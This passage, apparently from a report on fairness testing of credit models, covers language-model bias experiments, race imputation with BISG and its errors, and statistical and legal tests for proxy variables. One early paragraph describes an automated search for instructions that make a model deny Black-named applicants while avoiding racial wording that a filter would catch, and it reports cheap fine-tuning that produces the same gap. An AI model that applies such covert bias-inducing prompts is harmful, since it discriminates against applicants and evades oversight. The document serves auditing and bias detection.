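Researchers tested whether the difference could affect decisions by multiplying it by up to 40 and adding it to the model's internal numbers for 32 approved applications with white names. In some of the middle layers, this turned almost all the approvals into denials. Subtracting it from the numbers for approved applications with Black names had little effect. In a second model, Qwen2.5, decisions on applications with Black names were easier to reverse. A third model gave no reliable results.

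The experiment shows that the model contains information linked to race that can change its decisions, but not that this information changes them in normal use. The difference is usually only about 1% of the size of the numbers themselves, so multiplying it by 40 is a drastic intervention. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect, but they were also smaller, so the intervention was weaker.

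New instructions easily produced a gap, which is more worrying for a lender. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without changing approvals for white names. The table shows the best result from each of four searches, measured on 500 new pairs.

| What the instructions emphasized | Approved, white names | Approved, Black names |
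|---|---|---|
| Overall presentation, including name and region | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| How well the name fits the location | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| Career and residential background | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Whether the application seems familiar | 19.6% | 17.8% |

None of the instructions mentioned race, so a filter that looks for racial language would miss them. The two instructions that produced the largest gaps told the model to consider the applicant's name, which a careful reviewer might notice. The third did not, yet it still halved the approval rate for Black names relative to white ones. Retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's 12 billion parameters also produced a consistent gap, using less than a dollar of computing time.

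How a lender asks the model for a decision can also affect the result. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that bias against dialects grows when a model compares texts directly. A lender that tests applications one at a time but then has the model rank applicants against each other could therefore miss a gap between dialects. Paired tests are easy enough to repeat with the exact instructions and format that the lender uses, and again whenever either changes.

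## Testing when applicants' race or sex is not recorded

Nearly all of these tests depend on knowing which applicants belong to which group. Outside the mortgage market, testers usually have only imputed labels, which are estimates of each applicant's race or sex. Errors in these labels can hide a real proxy or make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

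The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and updates it with the applicant's address:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial or ethnic group, s is the surname and g is the area, often a census block group. P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's members nationwide who live in the area. The sum runs over all groups, so the probabilities add up to 1.

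Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and an applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black adults and 0.01% of its white adults. A Black adult is therefore three times as likely as a white adult to live there, so the probability that the applicant is Black is (0.40 × 3) / (0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 1), or 67%.

This area would have roughly 8,200 Black adults and 15,700 white adults, because the white population is so much larger nationally. An easy mistake is to put the area's own racial make-up into the formula, which would give 26%. That counts the national sizes of the groups twice, since the surname figures already reflect them.

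BISG assumes that surname and place are independent given race. For example, it assumes that Black people named Jones are as likely as other Black people to live in any given neighbourhood. This assumption often fails because relatives live near each other and immigrants from the same country settle together. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) notes that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian surnames across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to be Chinese.

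An extension called BIFSG multiplies each term by P(f | r), the share of the group's members who have the applicant's first name. This also requires first names to be independent of surname and place. According to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), the Census Bureau published its first table of first names by race from the 2020 census. Testers generally infer sex from the first name alone. The CFPB takes its estimates from Social Security records of baby names, which work well for names like Mary but poorly for names like Jordan that are given to both boys and girls.

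### How accurate the estimates are

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications whose applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Reported share | Estimated share | AUC | Correlation with reported race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82.9% | 79.7% | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Black | 6.2% | 7.5% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
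| Hispanic | 5.8% | 6.1% | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4.5% | 5.0% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Multiracial | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.68 | 0.05 |

The method ranks people well for the four largest groups and is nearly useless for the other two. It overestimates the number of minority applicants, probably because mortgage applicants are whiter than the general population counted in the census. The test also left out 12% of the original sample, almost all because their surnames were not on the census list of about 150,000 names, which is especially likely to omit minority surnames.

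Sorting people into groups can be unreliable even when the AUC is high. Some testers count an applicant as a member of a group only if the estimated probability of membership is at least 80%. In the CFPB's sample, this rule would undercount Hispanic applicants by 25%. Of the applicants it labelled Black, 89% would be Black, but it would identify only 39% of all Black applicants.

Later evaluations of BISG used voter files from southern states, where people report their race when they register. Greengard and Gelman found that BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of Florida's counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them. To correct the estimates, they used the voter files to see which surnames are common in which counties, then adjusted the totals to match a census survey. This reduced the average error in Florida from 10% to 4%.

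*How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) found that machine-learning methods classify individuals more accurately than BISG, but the accuracy of every method varied substantially between states. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the census table of surnames with simple lists of names typical of each group and performs about as well as BISG. This mainly helps in countries without such a table, so US lenders gain little from it.

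### How wrong labels hide a proxy

Sharma's test flags a variable if one of its values is concentrated enough in a protected group. With imputed labels, the tester adds up probabilities instead of counting people, and the estimated share becomes

estimated share = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀

where p is the true share, μ₁ is the average probability that the method gives to members of the group, and μ₀ is the average it gives to everyone else. In an example from Sharma, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1 for a group that makes up half of all applicants. A value whose holders are 95% members would then appear to be 86% members. It should just reach a threshold of 95%, but the test would miss it.

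Real labels can be much worse. The CFPB's published counts imply that Black applicants in its sample had an average probability of about 0.58 of being Black, compared with 0.04 for other applicants. A tester who flags values with a Bayes factor of 19 or more would flag a value here if at least 56% of the applicants who have it are Black. If the true share were 56%, the estimated share would be about 34%. Even a value found only among Black applicants would have an estimated share of 58%, barely enough to flag it.

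Imputed labels also weaken regression tests of whether a variable still predicts default within each group. In the first version of the earlier phone example, adding the group to the model lowers the phone's weight from 6 points to 0. Now suppose the tester's labels are wrong for a random 20% of each group. Among people labelled A, 15% of those with prepaid phones default, compared with 10.6% of the others. Among people labelled B, the rates are 19.4% and 15%. The phone therefore keeps a weight of 4.4 points, and the tester would conclude that nearly three quarters of its predictive power was genuine. Random errors of this kind favour the lender because they make a pure proxy look like a real predictor of default. Upstart's proxy score also relies on imputed labels and is open to the same problem.

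### How errors linked to place distort a gap

BISG is most likely to mislabel people whose neighbours mostly belong to another group. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) imagine a rich neighbourhood with 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood with the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. A tester who labels everyone as a member of their neighbourhood's majority group would find a gap of 100 points.

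The Northside example shows that the estimated gap can also be too small. Suppose a tester wants to know how much more often Black borrowers defaulted than white ones. The tester doesn't have the borrowers' names and knows only that 90% of Northside's borrowers and 10% of Southside's are Black. There are three common ways to estimate the gap.

| Method | Estimated gap in default rates |
|---|---|
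| Label everyone by the district's majority | 4.8 points |
| Count each person partly in each group, in proportion to the probabilities | 3.8 points |
| Regress default on the probability of being Black | 6.0 points |

If family savings explain the defaults, the true gap is 6.0 points, which is the regression's estimate. If the closed employer explains them, the true gap is 3.8 points, which is the weighted count's estimate. The regression assumes that district makes no difference to default within a race, while the weighted count assumes that race makes no difference within a district. The tester can't choose between them without already knowing why district predicts default, which a test for proxies is supposed to find out.

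Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used the real names of 1.85 million voters in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. The standard driver always had the same car, credit and driving record, so premiums could differ by race only through ZIP code, age and sex. The researchers then used BIFSG to estimate each voter's race and labelled each voter with the most likely group. About 22% of the voters labelled Black were white, and 32% of Black voters were labelled white.

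The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters. For the middle column, the researchers replaced each person's premium with the average for that person's true group, which isolates the effect of mixing the groups.

| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Imputed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

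Mixing alone would have reduced the estimated gap for Black voters by over a third, yet the full estimate was 29% too high. This was because the method labelled too many people Black in ZIP codes with relatively many Black voters, where premiums tended to be higher. After adjusting for age, sex and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still overestimated, at $2.27 with imputed race compared with $1.74 with self-reported race.

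The design probably overstates the influence of place, because the only personal details that affect these premiums are age, sex and ZIP code, whereas the interest rate on a loan also depends on the borrower's credit record. But studies of lending have also found that BISG can either overstate or understate disparities. In 2013 the car lender Ally Financial agreed to pay $98 million to settle a federal discrimination case that relied partly on BISG. A study for the car-finance industry, which had an interest in the result, then tested BISG on mortgages where the borrowers' race was known. It found that BISG inflated the gap in interest for Black borrowers by 87%, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites the opposite finding for small-business loans,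 where BISG with probability weights estimated a gap in approvals of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 points using labels based on images of the applicants.

### Testing location with labels derived from location

Imputed labels are least suitable for testing the standard example of a proxy, the applicant's neighbourhood. BISG already uses the address to estimate race, so a test of how well ZIP code predicts race will partly reproduce the census figures used to create the labels. Suppose newcomers have moved to Northside and only half of a lender's recent applicants from there are Black. Labels based on the district's old make-up would still give a share of 90%, and surnames would only partly correct the error.

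Explaining why location predicts default is harder still. If the labels come from district alone, everyone labelled Black lives in Northside and everyone labelled white lives in Southside, so the tester cannot compare the two districts within a labelled group. Adding surnames makes the comparison possible, but the result then depends heavily on the few people whose surnames outweigh their addresses in the labelling. The same difficulty affects any variable that differs by place, such as local house prices or the distance to a bank branch. It also arises with names if a language model processes them in an application and the tester infers race from the same names.

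A tester can avoid the circularity by estimating race from surnames alone, but this makes the estimates less accurate, especially for Black applicants. In the CFPB's sample, dropping the address lowered the correlation between estimated and reported race from 0.70 to 0.40 for Black applicants, but only from 0.81 to 0.78 for Hispanic applicants. Surname-only estimates are therefore a reasonable way to test whether ZIP code is a proxy for Hispanic ethnicity, but a poor way to test whether it is a proxy for being Black.

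Comparing areas instead of labelling individuals does not help much. Sandy and colleagues relate credit scores to the racial make-up of each ZIP code, using figures for mortgage applicants as well as residents because people who seek credit may differ from their neighbours. This comparison still cannot separate the effect of race from other effects of place. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co.* (1980), a plaintiff plotted Amoco's credit approval rates against the non-white share of every Atlanta ZIP code, and a federal court held that she had not made even an initial case of discrimination.

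### Ways to reduce the bias

The simplest correction for the local test is to lower its threshold. Sharma suggests using the share that a true proxy is expected to show, or about 34% instead of 56% in the CFPB's sample. The tester needs a sample with known labels to measure μ₁ and μ₀, and must assume that errors in the labels are unrelated to the variable under test. That assumption fails for location, so lowering the threshold cannot remove the circularity.

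Using the probabilities directly, as the CFPB does, avoids the undercounting that a cutoff causes. How the tester uses them matters a great deal. Fisher and colleagues, who work at the lending-software company Stratyfy, compared methods on 54,248 mortgage applications from Los Angeles in 2023. Black applicants' approval rate was 86.9% of the white rate. The public data contain no names, so the researchers repeatedly gave each applicant a random surname typical of that person's race. Weighting by the usual BISG probabilities missed the true ratio by 10.6 percentage points and made the gap look too small. A regression on the probabilities missed by only 2.2 points, once the researchers had also replaced the area's general racial mix with the mix among people with incomes like the applicants'. (Hispanic people make up 45% of the area's population but only 17% of these applicants.)

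The experiment's design gives the regression an advantage, because random surnames can be linked to approval only through race, while real surnames may also reflect class or country of origin. The regression is also more sensitive than weighting to a direct effect of place, as the employer example about Northside shows.

A more cautious tester can report the full range of gaps consistent with the data, and Xin and colleagues describe several methods for calculating it. In Northside, 57 of 500 borrowers defaulted, and between 7 and 57 of them could have been Black. In Southside, between 0 and 33 Black borrowers could have defaulted. The Black default rate could therefore have been anywhere from 15.2 points below the white rate to 18 points above it. This range is valid but far too wide to be useful, and surnames would narrow it only to the extent that they indicate race.

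Voluntary self-reporting is the only remedy that adds real information about race, and even a small sample could make the other methods more reliable. If 2,000 applicants answered and 120 of them (6%) were Black, a lender could measure μ₁ for Black applicants to within about 6 percentage points. It could also test location directly, though those 120 applicants would include too few defaults to show why location predicts repayment. The main risk is that people who answer differ from those who don't, for example because applicants who expect a refusal are less willing to state their race. Xin and colleagues mention another option from British government work, in which a trusted third party links a company's records to demographic data and runs the tests without telling the company anyone's race.

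## Why proxy effects are hard to separate from creditworthiness

A tester who knows every borrower's race and sex can still mistake a real sign of creditworthiness for a proxy, or approve a variable that should concern the lender. Better data would correct the mistakes that come from poor measurement, but not those that come from disagreement about which causes of default a lender may fairly consider.

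### Income lowered by past discrimination

Suppose employers in a town kept group B out of well-paid jobs for decades. As a result, 60% of group B and 30% of group A now have low incomes. In both groups, 12% of low-income borrowers default, compared with 4% of other borrowers. A lender that refuses all low-income applicants therefore rejects group B at twice the rate of group A.

Income passes the regression tests because its weight stays at 8 percentage points when the tester adds group membership to the model or fits the model to group A alone. But if group B's incomes would have matched group A's without the discrimination, the two groups would also have defaulted equally often, and the lender would have refused the same share of each. The difference in income accounts for the whole disparity between the groups, including the gap in default rates (8.8% in group B and 6.4% in group A).

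Statisticians call income a mediator in such a case, meaning a variable through which one thing affects another. The regression tests are designed to compare members of different groups who have the same income, so they miss mediated effects and cannot show why so many more members of group B have low incomes.

There is a serious case for calling this a proxy effect. A lender that relies on income carries the employers' discrimination over into mortgages and car loans. Its refusals can also widen the gap, because people who cannot borrow have no chance to build a good credit record. Unequal access to credit today then leads to unequal credit files later, which Blattner and Nelson call "credit score hysteresis". *Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* (2017) treats the total causal effect of a protected class on an outcome as discriminatory, which would include any part that runs through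 income. However, the paper chooses the total effect for the practical reason that it is the easiest to interpret and estimate.

The argument against treating income as a proxy is that it would predict default just as well in a town where everyone belonged to the same group. In *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, Lam (2024) draws a causal graph in which the protected class affects creditworthiness and creditworthiness affects default. Lam does not count credit-bureau data, bank cash flow and rent payments as proxies, because they measure creditworthiness. Hair length and taste in music are proxies, because they are related to default only through their link with race or sex.

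Under Tschantz's elements, income resembles the credit score in the earlier example. Its use produces unequal refusals, but its link with the group is not why the model uses it. The lender also refuses low-income borrowers from group A for the same reason.

The second side has the better argument about the word "proxy". If income in this example is a proxy, the term no longer distinguishes it from the prepaid phone in the earlier example, which gave the lender no information about a borrower except their probable group. But this does not show that lenders should be free to use income however they like, because a variable can correctly measure ability to repay and still pass on the effects of an injustice.

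Mediation is also harder to distinguish from proxy effects for variables such as zip code. Lam divides the link between zip code and creditworthiness into a legal path, by which living somewhere affects a person's finances, and an illegal path, which exists because race affects both. The closed employer in Northside would belong to the legal path. But if most Black borrowers live in Northside because of segregation, that path begins with race too. Race affects where people live, which affects whether they lose their jobs and, in turn, whether they default. Anyone who objects to using income in the first example has the same reason to object to using district here.

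### A valid variable that the lender measures badly

Lenders rarely have exact measures of what they want to know about a borrower. They may see one month's income instead of a typical year's, or a credit file that leaves out some of the person's debts. These measurement errors can make a valid variable look like a partial proxy.

Suppose that an applicant's true risk, u, fully determines the chance of default. The lender cannot see u, only a noisy reading of it, x. True risk has a variance of 1, and so does the noise, which is unrelated to anything else. Half the applicants belong to a protected class, and z is 1 for them and −1 for everyone else. Its correlation with true risk is 0.5, but it has no effect of its own: two people with the same u are equally likely to default, whatever their class. The best linear predictions of risk, with and without the class, are

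risk = 0.50x

risk = 0.43x + 0.29z

Adding the class cuts the weight on x by 14% and gives the class a substantial weight. The usual interpretation, that x is partly a proxy and that the class matters in its own right, is wrong on both points about how default arises in this example.

The model gives weight to class because class helps separate risk from noise. If an applicant's reading is 2, the best guess from the reading alone is a risk of 1, because about half of a reading that high is usually noise. If the applicant belongs to the class with the higher average risk, the high reading is less likely to be due to noise, and the best guess rises to 1.14. For someone outside that class, it falls to 0.57. A lender that could see u would not make this adjustment.

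The problem grows with the noise.

| Variance of the noise | Weight on x alone | Weight on x with the class added | Weight on the class | Fall in the weight on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 20% |

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* flags variables whose weight shifts by more than 10%, so it would flag x in the last two rows. But in a model with one variable, noise that is unrelated to the class can reduce the weight by at most the square of the correlation between the class and true risk, which is 25% here. The Federal Reserve's figures implied a correlation of roughly 0.3 between credit scores and being Black. If the correlation with true risk were similar, the limit would be 9%. Noise could therefore plausibly explain a small shift, but not the loss of most of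 a variable's weight.

A tester can check by measuring the variable again. If the lender averaged two independent readings of x, the variance of the noise would fall to 0.5. Adding the class would then cut the weight on x from 0.67 to 0.60, a fall of 10% instead of 14%, and the weight on the class would drop from 0.29 to 0.20. Better measurement would not change the result for the prepaid phone, because the lender already knows exactly who has one. The phone would still lose all its weight when the tester adds the group.

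#### Noisier scores for minority and low-income borrowers

Real credit data seem to be noisier for some groups than for others. Blattner and Nelson linked the credit reports of 50 million people to other records and examined how well mortgage applicants' VantageScore 3.0 scores at the time of application predicted serious delinquency over the next two years. For minority applicants, the AUC was 7% lower than for other applicants, and R-squared was 18% lower. For applicants in the bottom quarter by income, the AUC was 9% lower and R-squared 16% lower.

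A lower AUC is not proof of noise, because scores also rank people less well when their true risks are more alike. But the line relating scores to default was flatter for both groups, as noise would make it. Blattner and Nelson also built a model of mortgage lending that allowed the spread of true risk to differ between groups, and it still put the standard deviation of the noise for minority applicants at 2.2 times the figure for others. (They inferred who was a minority from names and addresses.)

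Unequal noise can mislead a tester who fits a separate model to each group. Suppose a variable measures true risk with some noise, and true risk has a variance of 1 within each group. If the noise has a variance of 0.25 in one group and a standard deviation 2.2 times as large in the other, its variance in the second group is 1.21. The variable would then get a weight of 0.80 in the first group and 0.45 in the second, although it measures the same thing in both and is a proxy in neither.

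Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, and also gave the smaller groups more influence in a shared model, but neither approach narrowed the accuracy gap between groups much. About half the gap came from what the credit files contained, such as few accounts, a short history, past defaults or only one type of loan. The rest was concentrated among people with no record of default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that some of these people's defaults may go unreported, and that default may be harder to predict for some groups.

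Noise can also explain why people from different groups default at different rates despite having the same score, which many observers take as a sign that the score is biased. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, noise alone produced this pattern, provided the groups' true risks differed. This may partly explain why the Federal Reserve found that Black borrowers defaulted somewhat more often than others with similar scores.

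### Defaults that the lender never sees or helps to cause

The lender's model and the tests of it both depend on records of who defaulted, which cover only approved loans. *Algorithmic Accountability*, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, describes a loan officer who judges applicants from low-paid occupations partly by how they dress. The officer lends only to the well-dressed ones, who do repay better, and doesn't record how anyone dressed.

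Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people from such an occupation apply. 300 are well dressed and would default 5% of the time, while the other 700 would default 20% of the time. Because the lender approves only the well-dressed applicants, its files show a default rate of 5%, although the rate for all 1,000 would have been 15.5%. If 8% of borrowers in other occupations default, a model trained on the files will associate the low-paid occupation with lower risk. A test that divides the variable's weight into its own effect and a proxy effect would then start from a weight with the wrong sign. The mistake is also likely to affect some protected classes more than others, because the mix of races and sexes varies by occupation.

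Blattner and Nelson used two partial methods to estimate how refused mortgage applicants would have repaid. More than 90% of the applicants in their data had some other loan, so they could check whether refused applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line. They also used the timing of bank examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to serve their local communities. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, so the data show how some borrowers they would normally have refused repay their mortgages. But repaying a credit card is different from repaying a mortgage, and the examination method provides little information about applicants who were far from being approved.

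#### When the terms of a loan affect repayment

A lender's decisions can also cause defaults. Lam's causal graph has an arrow from the lending decision, which includes the interest rate, to default. Lam does not estimate how strong this effect is, but it is plausible because a higher rate raises the monthly payment. A $20,000 loan over five years costs $387 a month at 6% interest and $445 at 12%.

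Suppose that 8% of borrowers default at a lower interest rate and 10% at a higher one, and that the lender charges the higher rate to everyone with a prepaid phone, for no good reason. Borrowers with prepaid phones will then default more often within each group, so the phone variable will pass the regression tests even though all of its predictive power comes from the lender's own interest rates.

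If the lender instead charged group B the higher rate, with or without a prepaid phone, group B would default more often and the phone would acquire a proxy effect. The test would detect that effect, but a tester might conclude that group B was riskier to begin with. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2021) cite evidence of such unequal pricing from their own separate research, in which online lenders charged minority homeowners higher rates even after the researchers controlled for credit risk. A lender could measure the effect of its prices by varying rates at random for a small number of similar borrowers. If a variable completely determines the rate, past records cannot separate the variable's own link to default from the effect of the rate.

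#### When the record of default is wrong

The recorded outcome may also differ from the one the lender cares about. In the best-known example, from health care, an insurer's algorithm used the cost of patients' care to estimate how sick they were. Care for Black patients had cost less than care for white patients with the same illnesses, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs.

Recorded default rates could differ between two groups even if their borrowers miss payments at the same rate. Suppose that 10% of borrowers in each group miss payments. The company that collects the payments lets 40% of these borrowers in group A postpone, but only 10% in group B, and it does not record postponed payments as defaults. The recorded default rate will be 6% for group A and 9% for group B, so any variable that reveals a borrower's group will help predict recorded default.

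Adding the group to the model would reveal this as a proxy effect, because the error depends on the group. An error that depends on the suspect variable is harder to detect. If the company offered postponements mainly to people without prepaid phones, regardless of group, having a prepaid phone would predict recorded default within each group, and this test would not flag it as a proxy.

### Two causal stories behind the same data

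Even accurate and complete records may fit more than one explanation. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) presents two causal scenarios that produce exactly the same data on race, repayment and a lender's score.

```
Stand-in story:  home language ← race → repayment → financial activity
Wealth story:    race → wealth → repayment
```

In one scenario, race is linked to repayment for reasons that the lender's data do not record. The lender has two variables: the language an applicant speaks at home, which reveals race but has no other connection with repayment, and financial activity, which is related to race only through repayment. The most accurate score adds the two, and so rates some applicants lower because of their race. In a second scenario, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs by race. The most accurate score is then wealth itself.

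The construction works as follows. Let race, a, be 1 for half of the applicants and −1 for the other half, and let repayment, y, be 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. In the stand-in story, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second repay. (These rates are unrealistic, but they keep the formulas simple.) Financial activity equals y plus noise with a variance of 1, and language reveals race perfectly, so the best score is

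score = a + financial activity

At any score r, the chance of repayment is 1/(1 + e⁻²ʳ), regardless of race. For the wealth story, Hardt and colleagues give wealth the same distribution as this score within each group, and set the chance of repayment at wealth w to 1/(1 + e⁻²ʷ). A tester who sees only race, repayment and the score cannot tell which story is true.

In both stories, people with the same score repay equally often whatever their race, so adding race to a model that already contains the score changes nothing. A regression test of the finished score would therefore find no proxy effect, even in the stand-in story, where the score is based almost directly on race. Testing the inputs separately would help if language were an imperfect indicator of race, because language would lose its weight once the tester added race. In this example language and race coincide, so that test can't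 separate their effects either.

The two stories call for different responses. Equalized odds, a common fairness rule, requires scores to have the same distribution for every race among people who repay, and also among people who default. In the stand-in story, the lender can satisfy the rule by dropping language. In the wealth story, the lender would have to subtract *a* from each person's wealth, which would give people of equal wealth different scores because of their race. This correction is arithmetically identical to dropping language in the stand-in story, but it introduces racial adjustments instead of removing racial profiling.

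Kilbertus and colleagues conclude from this pair that no criterion based only on the observed data can distinguish such cases. Causal definitions can distinguish them, but *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that these definitions require specifying the causal structure in advance, which is generally unknown.

Some of the evidence can come from outside the loan files. The simplest is what the columns mean, since a lender ought to know whether it recorded languages or assets. A tester could also use a change that affects wealth but not race, such as a grant awarded by lottery. If the wealth explanation is right, winners should repay more often, which the stand-in explanation gives no reason to expect. Another test is to compare people of the same race who speak different languages at home. If language is merely a stand-in for race, they should repay equally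 often.

Similarly, if a new employer opened in Northside and defaults fell among residents of both races, that would support the jobs explanation. But each kind of evidence requires an event or a comparison that a lender may never have, and a lender with hundreds of variables could hardly investigate all of them this way.

### The input accountability test

Bartlett and colleagues propose a test that starts from the legitimate factor a variable is supposed to measure. They base it on *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the Supreme Court struck down a prison's minimum height and weight requirements for guards. The prison argued that taller and heavier people tend to be stronger. But women tend to be shorter than men of the same strength, so a height rule turns away some women who are strong enough and admits some men who are not. The Court said the prison could test strength directly.

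The input accountability test has three steps.

1. Choose a legitimate target, such as strength for a prison guard or creditworthiness for a borrower.
2. Use past data to predict the suspect variable from the target, and keep the remainder, which is the part of the variable that the target does not explain.
3. Check whether the remainder is correlated with the protected class. If it is, the variable fails and the lender should exclude it.

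In symbols, the tester fits

x = a + b × target + remainder

and then compares the average remainder across classes. Most regression tests start from people with the same value of x and compare how often they default. This test starts from people who are equally creditworthy and compares their values of x. It puts the business-justification step of a disparate-impact case into statistical form.

In the version of the prepaid phone example where default depends on savings, 65% of borrowers without savings have prepaid phones, compared with 35% of those with savings. From savings alone, a tester would expect 57.5% of group B and 42.5% of group A to have prepaid phones. The actual figures are 80% and 20%. Savings therefore leave 45 points of the 60-percentage-point gap between the groups unexplained, so the phone fails the test.

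#### What the test does well

The test handles the noisy reading correctly. If the tester can measure true risk, u, what remains of x after accounting for u is pure noise. That noise is uncorrelated with the class, so x passes, whereas the coefficient shift would have wrongly flagged it. Under this test, a variable can be inaccurate and still pass, as long as its inaccuracy does not systematically count against one group.

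A model's accuracy does not show that it is fair to creditworthy minority applicants. Bartlett and colleagues imagine a lender that moves from 10 variables to thousands and raises its accuracy from 85% to 90%, but refuses more minority applicants. The lender would still have to test each new variable.

In a simulation of the prison case, Bartlett and colleagues found that the gap between men and women in meeting a height cutoff was 35 percentage points wider than their strength predicted. A measure of muscle mass showed no significant difference. When they simulated two million guards, a trivial difference in muscle mass became statistically significant, so they suggest also calculating how often a randomly chosen woman does worse than a randomly chosen man. She did worse about 50% of the time, as expected with an unbiased measure.

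Removing variables that fail the test may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, a 2020 presentation, applied the test to data from a European consumer lender. Three of the 37 selected variables failed for gender, and removing them lowered the model's AUC from 0.7434 to 0.7409. This result covers only one lender and one protected class. The researchers had also already limited the list to variables that made sense as predictors, and they kept the basic cash-flow variables throughout, so the result is weak evidence about a model built from thousands of unscreened variables.

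#### The difficulty of choosing and measuring the target

The test needs a measure of creditworthiness, and the obvious choice, whether people defaulted, gives misleading results. In the earlier credit score example, 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants scored below 660. Among all applicants, 75% of those who would default scored below 660, compared with 47% of those who would repay. If the tester uses default as the target, the expected shares below 660 are 50.3% for Black applicants and 49.7% for white applicants. Nearly all of the 20-point gap would be left in the remainder, and the score would fail the test even though it predicted default equally well for both groups.

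It fails because default is a very noisy measure of risk. Most people in the riskier half of that example still repay, so repayment is weak evidence of how risky a loan was. If the tester used each applicant's true risk as the target, the score would pass with no remainder. Even a moderately noisy target can make a variable fail when nothing is wrong with it. If the tester in the noisy-reading example replaces u with a second reading as noisy as x, the remainder has a correlation of 0.20 with the class, and x fails.

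Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that default is an imperfect measure of creditworthiness and suggest estimating it from a borrower's expected cash flow instead. They also warn of the opposite error, in which a biased variable passes the test because the target is biased too. If a prison measured strength by the ratings of managers who underrated women, height might appear to track "strength" fairly well for both sexes. Running the test with several measures of the target can expose this problem, if they do not all share the same bias.

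Better measurement doesn't settle what the target should include. A federal court in Illinois narrowed the choice for lenders in 1997, when it held that a lending practice with a disparate impact must have a "manifest relationship" to creditworthiness. Bartlett and colleagues infer that a lender may not choose profit as its target, because profit also depends on whether borrowers shop around for a better rate. But creditworthiness is also abstract, and someone has to decide which measurable factors make it up. Bartlett and colleagues include income, income growth, wealth and existing debt.

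A test for proxies that counts only a few traits as part of creditworthiness can reject useful variables. Someone's payment record, for example, may reflect how organized they are as well as how much money they have. If the test counts only money, and the part of the record that reflects other traits differs between groups, the record will fail even if it predicts default equally well in every group. Counting more traits makes it easier for a variable to pass. For example, if a lender persuades a court that living in a stable neighbourhood is part of creditworthiness, much of the link between district and race will disappear once the test accounts for creditworthiness, and district may pass.

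Once income is on the list of legitimate factors, it passes the test automatically, because no variation in income remains after the tester controls for income. In the town where employers kept group B out of good jobs, the lender could therefore keep refusing group B twice as often as group A. Bartlett and colleagues accept this consequence. They treat discrimination and fairness as separate matters, and they think any change to the list should come through legislation.

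## Removing, repairing or keeping a flagged variable

### What lenders do now

Interviews by Black and colleagues suggest that most US lenders either delete a suspect variable or write down a reason for keeping it. Lenders first rate each model by risk and give the closest review to those that approve or price loans. Reviewers then judge each variable by its connection with credit and its correlation with protected classes, and often sort them into the green, yellow and red lists described earlier.

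For the riskiest models, lenders also compare outcomes between groups. If the gap is large, they look for a model with a smaller gap, most often by drop-one analysis. An analyst removes one variable, retrains the model and notes how the gap and the accuracy change, then puts the variable back and removes the next. Several interviewees doubted that the method is enough for machine-learning models, and one engineer said it no longer works.

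A lawyer described a different check used at their institution, which compares a model's predicted default rates for each group with the group's past default rates and treats the model as low risk if the gap has not grown. This check cannot detect a proxy, because even a model that used race as an input would reproduce each race's past default rate almost exactly and pass.

Many lenders keep the people who build models away from data on applicants' race and sex. A separate team runs the fairness tests, and at some firms the modellers may not see the results. One engineer recalled that modellers would be told to change the model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates the gap between groups but limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times might work out the demographic data from the results.

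Lenders have not agreed on how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Some accept a loss of 1% or 2%. A former regulator had seen several that accept none, and one vendor had heard modellers call a change of 0.000001 in the AUC meaningful. Another vendor objected that lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, so they have little basis for calling a smaller loss intolerable when the purpose is fairness. The objection is reasonable, although any loss a lender accepts at the start adds to what the model loses later.

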